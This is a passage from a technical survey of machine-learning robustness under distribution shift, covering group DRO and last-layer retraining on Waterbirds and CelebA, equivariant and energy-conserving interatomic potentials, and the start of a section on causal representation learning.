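Son and colleagues also found that directly imposing domain invariance on CLIP's encoder gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. Their alternative, CLIP-DCA, lets the encoder keep information about style but is meant to keep that information out of the classification. One output layer learns to describe an image's style and another to identify its class, and a penalty discourages correlation between the two outputs. Son and colleagues report clear gains over other fine-tuning methods on the most unfamiliar datasets and similar performance on the rest. However, the penalty as they describe it compares only corresponding components of the two outputs, so the first component of the class output could copy the second component of the style output without being penalized.

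### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

Matching can help only if the domains differ in something that the head would otherwise misuse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a horse has the same label in a drawing as in a photo. ERM should do well on such data, as Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated. In Colored MNIST, both colours are equally common in every domain, so an unconditional matching penalty does not remove the colour feature, even though its relation to the label reverses at test. Conditional alignment would penalise the feature, because the mix of colours within each class changes between domains.

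The pneumonia example lies between these cases. The hospitals' images look different, and a matching penalty can remove that difference, but the hospitals also differ in how common the disease is, so removing it harms accuracy. Camera traps are a closer natural equivalent, because each location has its own background and its own mix of species. In WILDS, the training images come from 243 locations and show 182 species, and the test images come from new locations. Nguyen and colleagues compared MESSI on this data with an otherwise similar mixture of experts that does no matching. They used the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives every species equal weight. MESSI raised the score from 26.7 to 33.2 at new locations, but also from 47.3 to 51.1 on new images from the training locations, so more than half of the improvement may be unrelated to the change of location.

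## Retraining only the last layer

Invariance penalties and distribution matching change how the whole network trains, on the assumption that ordinary training (ERM) learns the wrong features. The network may instead learn both the right and the wrong features, with a last layer (the head) that gives too much weight to the wrong ones. To test this, researchers freeze the features of a trained network and fit a new head on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. If the new head does well, the features were adequate and the old head's weighting caused the errors.

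### Waterbirds and CelebA

The usual dataset for this experiment is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, so the background is a spurious feature. Bird type and background together define four groups:

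| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of images with these proportions, but wrong on every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups.

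CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has a natural correlation of the same kind. The task is to recognise blond hair, and 94% of the blond people are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Sagawa and colleagues used these datasets to test group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the whole network to minimise the loss in the worst group:

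$$\min_{f, W, b} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(W f(x_i) + b, \; y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and takes a gradient step in proportion to $q_g$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With $\eta = 1$ and one example from each, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the network now learns mostly from the second group.

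For convex losses, minimising a worst-case loss is equivalent to ERM with suitable fixed weights, but Sagawa and colleagues show that this equivalence can fail for neural networks. On Waterbirds, weighting each group by the inverse of its size gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On a language task, the fixed weights did worse than unweighted ERM.

The group DRO objective alone is not enough, because a large network can fit every training example and bring the loss close to zero in all groups. With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 86.7% only after the researchers raised the penalty on large weights a thousandfold, which kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With the same penalty, ERM fell to 37.8%.

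The model also overfits small groups more, so the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the algorithm gives more weight to waterbirds on land. Such adjustments raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Refitting the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained with ERM had already learned to recognise the birds. A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images, but 93.7% with the same birds on plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94% when the test backgrounds were replaced with grey.

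They also found that the bird and the background contribute to the logits almost independently, and that the two contributions add together. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the logit of the correct class and a misleading background subtracts 3. The logit is then $-1$ and the prediction is wrong. With the same features, a head that ignores the background would produce a logit of 2 and predict correctly.

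Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), looks for such a head:

1. Train the network with ERM, without any group labels.
2. Discard the head and compute the features of a held-out validation set.
3. Keep all validation images from the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
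5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, each fit has about 500 images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy there was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
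| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Group DRO needs a group label for each of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and the 162,770 in CelebA, and for the validation images used to choose its settings. DFR needs group labels only for the validation images, of which Waterbirds has about 1,200.

That number makes DFR look somewhat better than it is, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set by design. With the training set's proportions, the validation set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, enough for a balanced set of only 56 images. But refitting worked on CelebA too, which they could not balance this way. Kirichenko and colleagues also point to a later method by Qiu and colleagues that does not need a group-balanced set. It refits the head on withheld training images and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

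The images used for refitting should be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head on a balanced subset of the CelebA training images, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they left all blond men out of the first stage and used them only for refitting. They argue that training changes the features of the images it uses, so a rare group's training images no longer have the same feature distribution as new images from that group. The result also shows that the network had learned a usable feature for blond hair without seeing any blond men.

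### What robust training changes

If group DRO learns better features than ERM, its networks should still do better after both are given a new last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison on four image and two text datasets. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After retraining, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from a better last layer.

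But Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning. A network pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new head, and training it on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network whose pretraining data included many of the same kinds of bird, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. On the other datasets, training improved the features of every network tested. Izmailov and colleagues also found that the choice of architecture and pretraining affected the features much more than the training method did.

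Their chest X-rays are closer to the pneumonia example. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images show a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. Refitting the last layer often helped little. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original head already weighted the features correctly. But refitting would also help little if the features lacked the information needed to recognise a collapsed lung without a drain, because a new head cannot add information.

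### A new head for a new domain

All four Waterbirds groups occur in training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about domains that are absent from training. They trained networks with ERM on the training domains of several DomainBed datasets, froze the features, and fitted a linear head on labelled images from all domains, including the test domain. They call this cheating, although they tested the head on images that were not used to fit it.

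The new head was about 10–15 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a network trained end to end on all domains, with a gap of about five points on a few of them. The procedure did not work reliably on pretrained features without ERM training on the task, so the large number of features alone does not explain the result.

The experiment establishes that the features contain the necessary information. It does not establish that the training domains reveal how to weight them, and in domain generalization there are no labels from the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore developed DARE (domain-adjusted regression), which learns a head $\beta$ for $K$ classes from the training domains alone. With $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ as the mean and covariance of the frozen features in domain $e$, it solves

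$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb E_e\, \ell\big(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2} z, \; y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2} \mu_e\big) = \tfrac{1}{K} \mathbf 1 \;\text{ for every } e$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ gives the features of every domain a variance of 1 in each direction and removes their correlations. For example, if a feature has a standard deviation of 2 in one hospital and 0.5 in another, DARE divides it by 2 in the first and by 0.5 in the second. CORAL trains the network until the covariances match, whereas DARE rescales features that the network has already learned. The constraint makes the head neutral at each domain's mean, in the hope that the unknown mean of a new domain will not matter either. To adjust for a new domain's covariance, DARE averages the adjustments from the training domains.

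Like unconditional matching, the constraint can do harm when class frequencies differ. Suppose the shadow on the lung has the feature value $+1$ in sick patients and $-1$ in healthy ones, and 20% of patients are sick in one hospital and 80% in the other. The feature's mean is then $-0.6$ in the first hospital and $+0.6$ in the second. A head that uses only the shadow and is neutral at both means must give it a weight of zero. In practice, DARE applies the constraint as a penalty, which reduces the problem.

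On frozen features, DARE did as well as earlier methods or better. Several of those methods had done worse than ERM when used to train whole networks, but often beat it when used to train only the head. This is further evidence that such methods mainly help with weighting the features.

### When the last layer lacks the feature

Retraining the head cannot help if the network never learned the feature the head needs. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of only 53.9% on Waterbirds, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn to recognise birds from scratch. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many images, it reached 85.0% without pretraining.

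A spurious feature that perfectly predicts the label can also keep a network from learning a harder feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, but in one version the digit also predicted it perfectly. Features learned from that version were about as useful for telling cars from trucks as features from a network trained only on the digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy. When the digit was wrong in 1% of the training images, refitting the last layer brought accuracy close to the best achievable.

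Refitting the last layer also only partly reduces image networks' preference for texture. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, a standard ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images without their natural texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

In other cases, the network has the information but loses it before the last layer. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted a linear probe after every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. They used eleven image datasets, including drawings and versions of CIFAR-10 with noise or blur. On the datasets that seemed least like the pretraining data, probes on intermediate layers did better than probes on the final ones.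 When they fine-tuned the network on a dataset, the last layers became the best again, so the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the decline. Neural collapse is one possible explanation, since it removes differences that the pretraining classes do not require.

The best place to probe also depended on the shift. Each transformer layer contains a small feedforward network that expands the features to four times their number and then compresses them. On CIFAR-10 with motion blur, the best probe on the expanded features was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.8% for the best probe on a layer's normal output. On undistorted CIFAR-10, the expanded features did worse, at 85.3% compared with 92.1%.

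Odonnat and colleagues tested only one network, and they inferred the size of the shift from how much fine-tuning improved accuracy instead of measuring it directly. Their probes were trained on labels from the new dataset, so the results, like those of the cheating experiment, show what the features contain, not whether an existing head would keep working.

One remedy is to refit the classifier on features selected from all layers, because networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that this significantly improves worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

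### Confidence and the rare groups

Confidence scores can partly compensate for a bad head. In the example with additive logits, a bird on the matching background has a logit of $2 + 3 = 5$, so the classifier chooses the right class with 99% confidence. On the wrong background, the logit is $2 - 3 = -1$, so it chooses the wrong class with 73% confidence. A system that answers only above 90% confidence would avoid these errors, but it would never identify a waterbird on land. A refitted head that gave both images a logit of 2 would classify both correctly. If the background contributed 6 instead of 3, the classifier would choose the wrong class with 98% confidence, and the threshold would not prevent the error.

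Calibration on the pooled data barely shows that the model relies on the background, just as it barely shows reliance on colour in Colored MNIST. Measuring calibration within each group would show this reliance, but it requires the same group labels as refitting the last layer.

Refitting creates a calibration problem of its own. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images but half of any group-balanced set, so the new head overestimates their probability when the original proportions apply. The correction for label shift also works here, changing a probability of 0.5 for waterbird to 0.23. The mismatch in proportions may explain part of DFR's lower average accuracy on Waterbirds. The new head also ignores the background, which was helpful for 95% of the images.

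### When the right features depend on the context

Refitting on balanced data treats the background as useless everywhere. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, argue that many features are spurious in some contexts and essential in others. A self-driving car should not run a red light because the car in the next lane does. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian the self-driving car cannot see, so a model that always ignores the next lane is dangerous there.

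The background can be useful when something hides the object. Suppose a branch covers the bird in a Waterbirds image. A head refitted on group-balanced data has learned that the background does not predict the label, so its prediction is a guess. If birds still appear in their usual habitats, a prediction based on the background would be right 95% of the time. Group DRO has the same problem unless its groups also distinguish visible birds from hidden ones.

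Ghosal and colleagues tried having a model request more labelled data wherever it was unsure, but this failed in their experiments. They suspect that uncertainty estimates become unreliable when the relevant features change with an unlabelled context.

In their own method, explicit non-spurious feature prediction (ENP), annotators mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples, and a first model learns to predict this for new inputs. A second model then learns the task while being trained to be insensitive to the features that the first model predicts are irrelevant. Ghosal and colleagues report gains over other methods of around 15% on simulated control tasks, 6% on image classification and 5% on predicting the movement of real vehicles. Annotators must be able to name the relevant features, which is easier for a car in the next lane than for the subtle marks that an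 X-ray machine leaves on its images.

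## Building in a known symmetry

Annotators use judgement to mark the relevant features, but for molecules, researchers know from physics that some features are irrelevant. Rotating a molecule in empty space does not change its energy, so a network that predicts the energy can safely ignore the molecule's orientation. Researchers can build this symmetry into the architecture, so that the predicted energy is exactly the same in every orientation, whatever the weights are.

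A group is a set of transformations, such as all rotations, in which any two combine into another member and each has an inverse. A function $f$ is invariant under the group if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ and input $x$. It is equivariant if its output transforms along with its input:

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

The energy of a molecule is invariant under rotation, while the forces on its atoms are equivariant, meaning that they rotate with the molecule. Invariance in IRM instead means that the same head is best in every environment.

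### Why one orientation is enough

Consider an atom at the origin of a plane, and a model that predicts the force on it from the positions $r_j$ of its neighbours:

$$f(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \sum_j \varphi(\|r_j\|)\, r_j$$

Here $\varphi$ is a learned function of distance. Suppose the neighbours are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, with $\varphi(1) = 3$ and $\varphi(2) = 0.5$. The predicted force is $(3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1)$. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the neighbours to $(0, 1)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the prediction becomes $(0, 3) + (-1, 0) = (-1, 3)$. This is the old force after the same quarter turn. Any rotation $R$ gives the same agreement, because rotations preserve lengths and can move outside the sum:

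$$\sum_j \varphi(\|R r_j\|)\, R r_j = R \sum_j \varphi(\|r_j\|)\, r_j$$

Training changes only $\varphi$, and the equation holds for every $\varphi$, so the training data need not contain the new orientation. The true force also rotates, so the difference between the predicted and true forces stays the same length. The model is therefore equally accurate at every orientation.

A model without the constraint has no such guarantee. Suppose the true force from a single neighbour at $r$ is $3r$, and the neighbour always lies on the horizontal axis in training. The predictor $(x, y) \mapsto (3x, 0)$ fits these data perfectly. For a neighbour at $(0, 1)$, it predicts zero force, but the true force is $(0, 3)$.

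Data augmentation adds rotated copies of the training examples, which encourages equivariance without guaranteeing it. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many copies an atomic model would need. They assume that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre), and that atoms up to about 4 ångström away matter. The surface of a sphere of that radius fits about 20,000 patches 0.1 ångström wide, so a model would need roughly 20,000 orientations. Large datasets make this feasible because they contain similar groups of atoms at many orientations. By contrast, learning to ignore the order in which a file lists 30 neighbours would take $30!$ copies, about $3 \times 10^{32}$, so nearly all current models build that symmetry in.

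Learned symmetry is also weaker on new data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how far image networks violate a symmetry, and reports larger violations on test and out-of-distribution data than on training data for every class of model, including networks designed to be equivariant. The paper attributes the violations mainly to aliasing, which occurs when a layer produces detail too fine for its pixel grid. Atomic models largely avoid this problem because they work with coordinates instead of pixels.

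### Carrying vectors through a network

A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. It is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, which are too slow for long simulations. Many earlier network potentials used only distances between atoms, which rotation does not change. But distances from a central atom cannot distinguish two neighbours at distance 1 on opposite sides of it from two at a right angle. Adding the unit vectors that point to the neighbours distinguishes these cases, since the sum has length 0 in the first and $\sqrt 2$ in the second.

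Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021), in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, therefore developed NequIP, whose features include vectors. E(3) is the group of rotations, reflections and translations in three dimensions. The network works as follows:

1. It links atoms that are close together and gives each atom starting features that depend only on its element.
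2. For each link, it multiplies a learned function of the distance by fixed functions of the direction, called spherical harmonics. The simplest is constant, the next is the direction itself, and higher orders describe finer angular patterns.
3. It combines the result with the neighbour's features by operations that respect rotation. For example, a number times a vector gives a vector, and two vectors give a number (the dot product) or another vector (the cross product).
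4. It adds up the contributions from all neighbours, applies a nonlinear function and repeats the process in the next layer.
5. The last layer outputs one number per atom, and the sum of these numbers is the energy.

The nonlinear function in step 4 must also preserve the symmetry. Setting negative components to zero, as many networks do, leaves $(1, 0)$ unchanged but turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$, so a half turn of the input no longer produces a half turn of the output. NequIP instead multiplies each vector by a number computed from rotation-invariant features. When a molecule rotates, the vector features in every layer rotate with it, but the predicted energy stays the same.

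The constraint reduces the training data needed because the network does not have to learn the same interaction separately at each orientation. Batzner and colleagues report accurate potentials from fewer than 1,000 reference calculations, and in some cases from 100. They also report outperforming existing models trained on up to a thousand times as much data. That is the most favourable comparison, but a much smaller saving would still matter when each label takes a lot of computation.

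### Forces that conserve energy

NequIP calculates the force on each atom as the negative derivative of the predicted energy, $F_i = -\partial E/\partial r_i$. This guarantees that a simulated isolated system conserves energy, apart from small errors due to the finite time step. The forces change the kinetic energy $K$ at the rate $\sum_i F_i \cdot v_i$, where $v_i$ is the velocity of atom $i$, so

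$$\frac{d}{dt}(K + E) = \sum_i F_i \cdot v_i + \sum_i \frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i} \cdot v_i = 0$$

A force can have rotational symmetry without conserving energy. The force $f(x, y) = (-y, x)$ is equivariant under rotations of the plane, but it always pushes anticlockwise. A particle going anticlockwise round the unit circle gains $2\pi$ units of energy on every lap, so this force cannot be the derivative of any energy function.

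Some models nevertheless predict forces directly, because skipping the derivative makes them two to three times faster. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested the consequences in simulations of liquid water. They measured the violation by the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the forces with respect to the positions, which is symmetric if the forces conserve energy:

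$$\lambda = \frac{\|J - J^\top\|}{2\,\|J\|}$$

The value is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for the anticlockwise force above. It was only 0.004 for a version of the PET model that predicted forces directly. That version's mean force error was 24.8 meV per ångström, about 30% higher than the 19.4 for a version that derived forces from the energy.

These small errors accumulated. In a simulation that should have conserved energy, the direct-force model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). ORB, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this water data, heated it ten times as fast. The version with energy-derived forces also made errors, but the water's temperature only fluctuated around its starting value.

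A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities during the simulation, hid the problem without solving it. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the temperature right but slowed diffusion about fivefold, so a simulation needed more steps to cover the same range of arrangements. A thermostat that adjusted only the total kinetic energy left oxygen atoms 10 degrees too hot and hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold.

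A model cannot learn energy conservation from augmentation, because conservation is a property of derivatives and no transformation of the input expresses it. Adding $\lambda$ to the training loss is possible but takes a lot of computation, since computing $J$ exactly can take three extra evaluations per atom. Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. In their simulations, a model that used direct forces at most steps and corrected them with energy-derived forces at every eighth step gave practically the same results as a fully conservative model. This combination was only about 20% slower than using direct forces alone.

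### Whether the constraint pays at scale

With enough data and computing power, a simpler network might learn the symmetry for itself. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, examined this with simulated collisions between three to ten rigid objects. The networks received a scene at two moments and predicted it at a third. One was a standard transformer and the other an equivariant transformer of similar structure. For training budgets $C$ between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, the lowest achievable losses were about

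$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

By these formulas, the standard transformer's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant transformer's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The decline in this ratio may not be real, because the exponents are equal within statistical uncertainty.

A twofold difference is substantial, since the standard transformer needs about 13 times the compute to halve its loss. However, the compute budgets count theoretical operations, not training time. Models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, partly because the equivariant transformer's many small operations ran inefficiently on the hardware. This slowdown could cancel most of the equivariant transformer's advantage. Augmentation was also a good substitute when data were scarce, since an augmented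 standard transformer was as accurate as the equivariant one after thousands of passes over a small training set.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and fitted the same type of formula.

| Network | Geometric features | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
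|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Relative positions, no rotation constraint | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.40 | 60% |

Substitutes for the built-in symmetry did not close this gap. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a loss on five rotated copies of each molecule, training took six times the compute and the exponent stayed the same. Averaging predictions over rotations at test time lowered the error by at most a constant factor.

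However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles as features, yet it scaled better than EGNN, perhaps because each of its messages combines information from four atoms. Raising the order of eSEN's tensors from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, even though eSEN is equivariant at both settings. Richer geometric features may therefore explain part of the trend.

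Results from larger models support this doubt. In 2026, Bigi and colleagues trained a version of PET with 730 million parameters on three large materials datasets. PET builds in symmetry under translation and reordering of the atoms but learns rotational symmetry from data. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, its F1 score was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN and 0.906 for NequIP. A smaller PET, trained on molecules, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. The smaller PET trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN, but probably used about the same compute. PET is more elaborate than the unconstrained network in the scaling study, so that network's poor exponent need not come from its lack of built-in symmetry.

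Equivariant models have improved too. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports leading speeds and high accuracy for models based on NequIP and a related architecture, Allegro. It concludes that more accurate materials discovery will depend on more diverse data and better reference calculations for transition-metal compounds. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) still treats the choice between built-in physics and greater scale as open. For rotations, the evidence favours the constraint when data are scarce but is inconclusive for the largest models. The evidence for building in energy conservation is stronger, because models that predict forces directly often fail in simulations even when their test errors are good.

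Exact symmetry can also keep a search for stable structures stuck at an unstable one. If a rotation $R$ leaves a structure unchanged, then $f(x) = f(Rx) = R f(x)$, so $R$ must also leave the predicted force unchanged. In a body-centred cubic crystal, so many rotations leave an atom's surroundings unchanged that the predicted force on it must be zero. Bigi and colleagues show this for titanium, whose cubic structure is unstable at low temperature. A search that starts from this structure never leaves it if the model is equivariant, whereas PET's small symmetry errors push the crystal towards a more stable arrangement. The zero force is correct, like that on a pencil balanced on its tip, so PET escapes only because of its errors. The same errors can cause problems elsewhere. When PET relaxed 256,963 structures, standard software recognised the original symmetry in only 70% of the results, or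 88% with a looser tolerance.

### When the symmetry does not hold

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9. A classifier that is invariant under all rotations must therefore give both digits the same output. If the ten digits are equally common and the two shapes match exactly, it misclassifies at least half of the 6s and 9s, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. More training data cannot raise this limit, because no setting of the weights can distinguish the two digits.

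Adding an input can sometimes restore a symmetry. Gravity breaks the rotational symmetry of falling objects, since a block on its side falls differently from an upright one. Brehmer and colleagues supplied the direction of gravity as an input and rotated it along with the scene, which made the symmetry exact again. For the digits, the equivalent input would be an arrow marking the top of the page.

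If no such input is available, the network can be approximately equivariant. One design adds a small unconstrained part to an invariant one and penalises its size:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{inv}}(x) + f_{\text{free}}(x), \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda\, \|f_{\text{free}}(x)\|^2$$

The invariant part can recognise most digits, while the free part only needs to learn what distinguishes a 6 from a 9. Another option is to require invariance only under small rotations, since a 6 tilted by 15 degrees is still a 6. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* notes that many practical problems need only approximate, local symmetry. It also reports that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. Both options give up the guarantee for orientations absent from training, because the free part can behave unpredictably there.

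A symmetry can hold for the task as a whole but not for the training distribution. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains a network to help draw samples from probability distributions. In its scale-equivariant version, stretching a distribution stretches the samples by the same factor. This version generalised better than the unconstrained one to modified families of distributions but performed somewhat worse on the training family. The paper suggests that without the constraint, the network learned the typical scale of the training family, a spurious feature that was useful for that family but misleading elsewhere.

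### Shifts outside the symmetry

Equivariance relates a molecule only to rotated, reflected or shifted copies of itself, so it gives no guarantee for a molecule with new elements or a different arrangement of atoms. In *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025) tested four large models, including the equivariant MACE-OFF, MACE-MP and EquiformerV2. They counted a structure as out of distribution if its size, connectivity or typical force was more than one standard deviation from the training mean. They measured connectivity by linking nearby atoms into a graph and comparing the eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian with the training average. Force errors were 2 to 10 times as large on the out-of-distribution structures, even though EquiformerV2 had trained on more than 100 million structures.

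Kreiman and Krishnapriyan suspect that the models overfit to their training structures, and they tried two remedies that need no quantum-mechanical labels for the new molecules. The first changes the distance within which the network links atoms, so that a new molecule's graph resembles the training graphs. For MACE-OFF, this lowered the mean force error on 10,000 new molecules only slightly, from 26.75 to 26.0 meV per ångström.

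The second remedy, test-time training, changes the features. During training, the network GemNet-T also learns to predict the output of a fast, approximate force field from the same features. For a new molecule, this force field supplies labels, and a few training steps adjust the features to fit them while the heads stay fixed. This lowered the error on new molecules from 22.9 to 19.9. The error on familiar molecules was 12.9, so the method closed about 30% of the gap. In a harder test, a related network was trained only on aspirin, benzene and uracil and then used to simulate toluene and naphthalene. The simulations were stable with test-time training. Without it, they were unstable even with time steps 5,000 times shorter.

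### What symmetry implies for uncertainty

If a model is exactly symmetric under rotation, an error rate measured at one orientation applies to all of them, so a shift that changes only orientation needs no separate uncertainty estimate. Conformal prediction also keeps its coverage guarantee under such a shift, provided that rotating an example leaves its score unchanged.

An equivariant network that is wrong about a molecule is equally wrong at every orientation, so its consistency is no evidence of accuracy. With an unconstrained network, disagreement between orientations gives a lower bound on the error. If its energy predictions for two orientations of a molecule differ by 10 meV, at least one of them must be wrong by 5 meV or more. For an invariant energy model the difference is always zero, just as $\lambda$ is zero for any force derived from an energy, however inaccurate.

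Invariance can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. If a classifier learns the digits 0 to 8 and is invariant under rotation, it gives a 9 that looks like an upside-down 6 the same features as a 6. This is feature collapse again, but here it follows from the constraint. Similarly, a network that is invariant under reflection cannot detect a mirrored chest X-ray.

Detecting new chemistry therefore requires other information, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a direct comparison with the training structures. One can compute a molecule's size, composition and connectivity before making any prediction, and Kreiman and Krishnapriyan found that errors grew as these properties differed more from those in the training data. Unusually strong forces were another warning sign, but measuring them requires the computationally demanding calculation that the model is meant to replace.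 The model's own forces may be a poor substitute, because earlier work they cite found that such models systematically underpredict the energy surfaces from which forces derive.

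## Recovering the causal factors behind the data

Researchers can build rotational symmetry into a network because they know exactly what a rotation does to the input, but nobody can specify exactly how a new scanner or a different patient population changes the pixels of an X-ray. Causal representation learning tries to learn this from data. It assumes that a few separate causes produced each input and trains a network to represent each cause with its own feature. A change in one cause should then change only that feature. If a hospital replaced its X-ray machine, the feature for the machine would change but the feature for the shadow on the lung would not, so a head that used only the shadow feature would keep working.

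Researchers call these causes latent factors, because the training data usually do not record them. A mixing function $g$ turns the factors $s$ into the observed input $x = g(s)$. The factors can influence each other, as when a disease causes a fever. An intervention changes one factor directly instead of through its usual causes, as when a drug lowers the fever but leaves the disease untreated. A representation is disentangled if each feature depends on only one factor. The factors are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them, apart from harmless differences such as the order or scale of the features.

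### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that learning disentangled features from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Two factors are enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose the brightness $s_1$ and the colour $s_2$ of a lamp vary independently, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and consider

$$u_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

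These two variables are also independent standard Gaussians. Since one can compute $s$ from $u$, another mixing function produces the same images from $u$. Unlabelled images therefore cannot show whether $s$ or $u$ contains the true factors, however many images there are. The same problem arises for other continuous factors, because one can convert them to Gaussians one at a time, mix them in the same way and convert them back.

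Interventions can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the lamp is brighter by 1 on average in a second set of images. This changes one factor in $s$ but both factors in $u$, by 0.71 each. A method that assumes each intervention affects a single factor can therefore reject $u$. Other methods get the missing information from several kinds of measurement of the same event, or from sequences over time.

### The light tunnel

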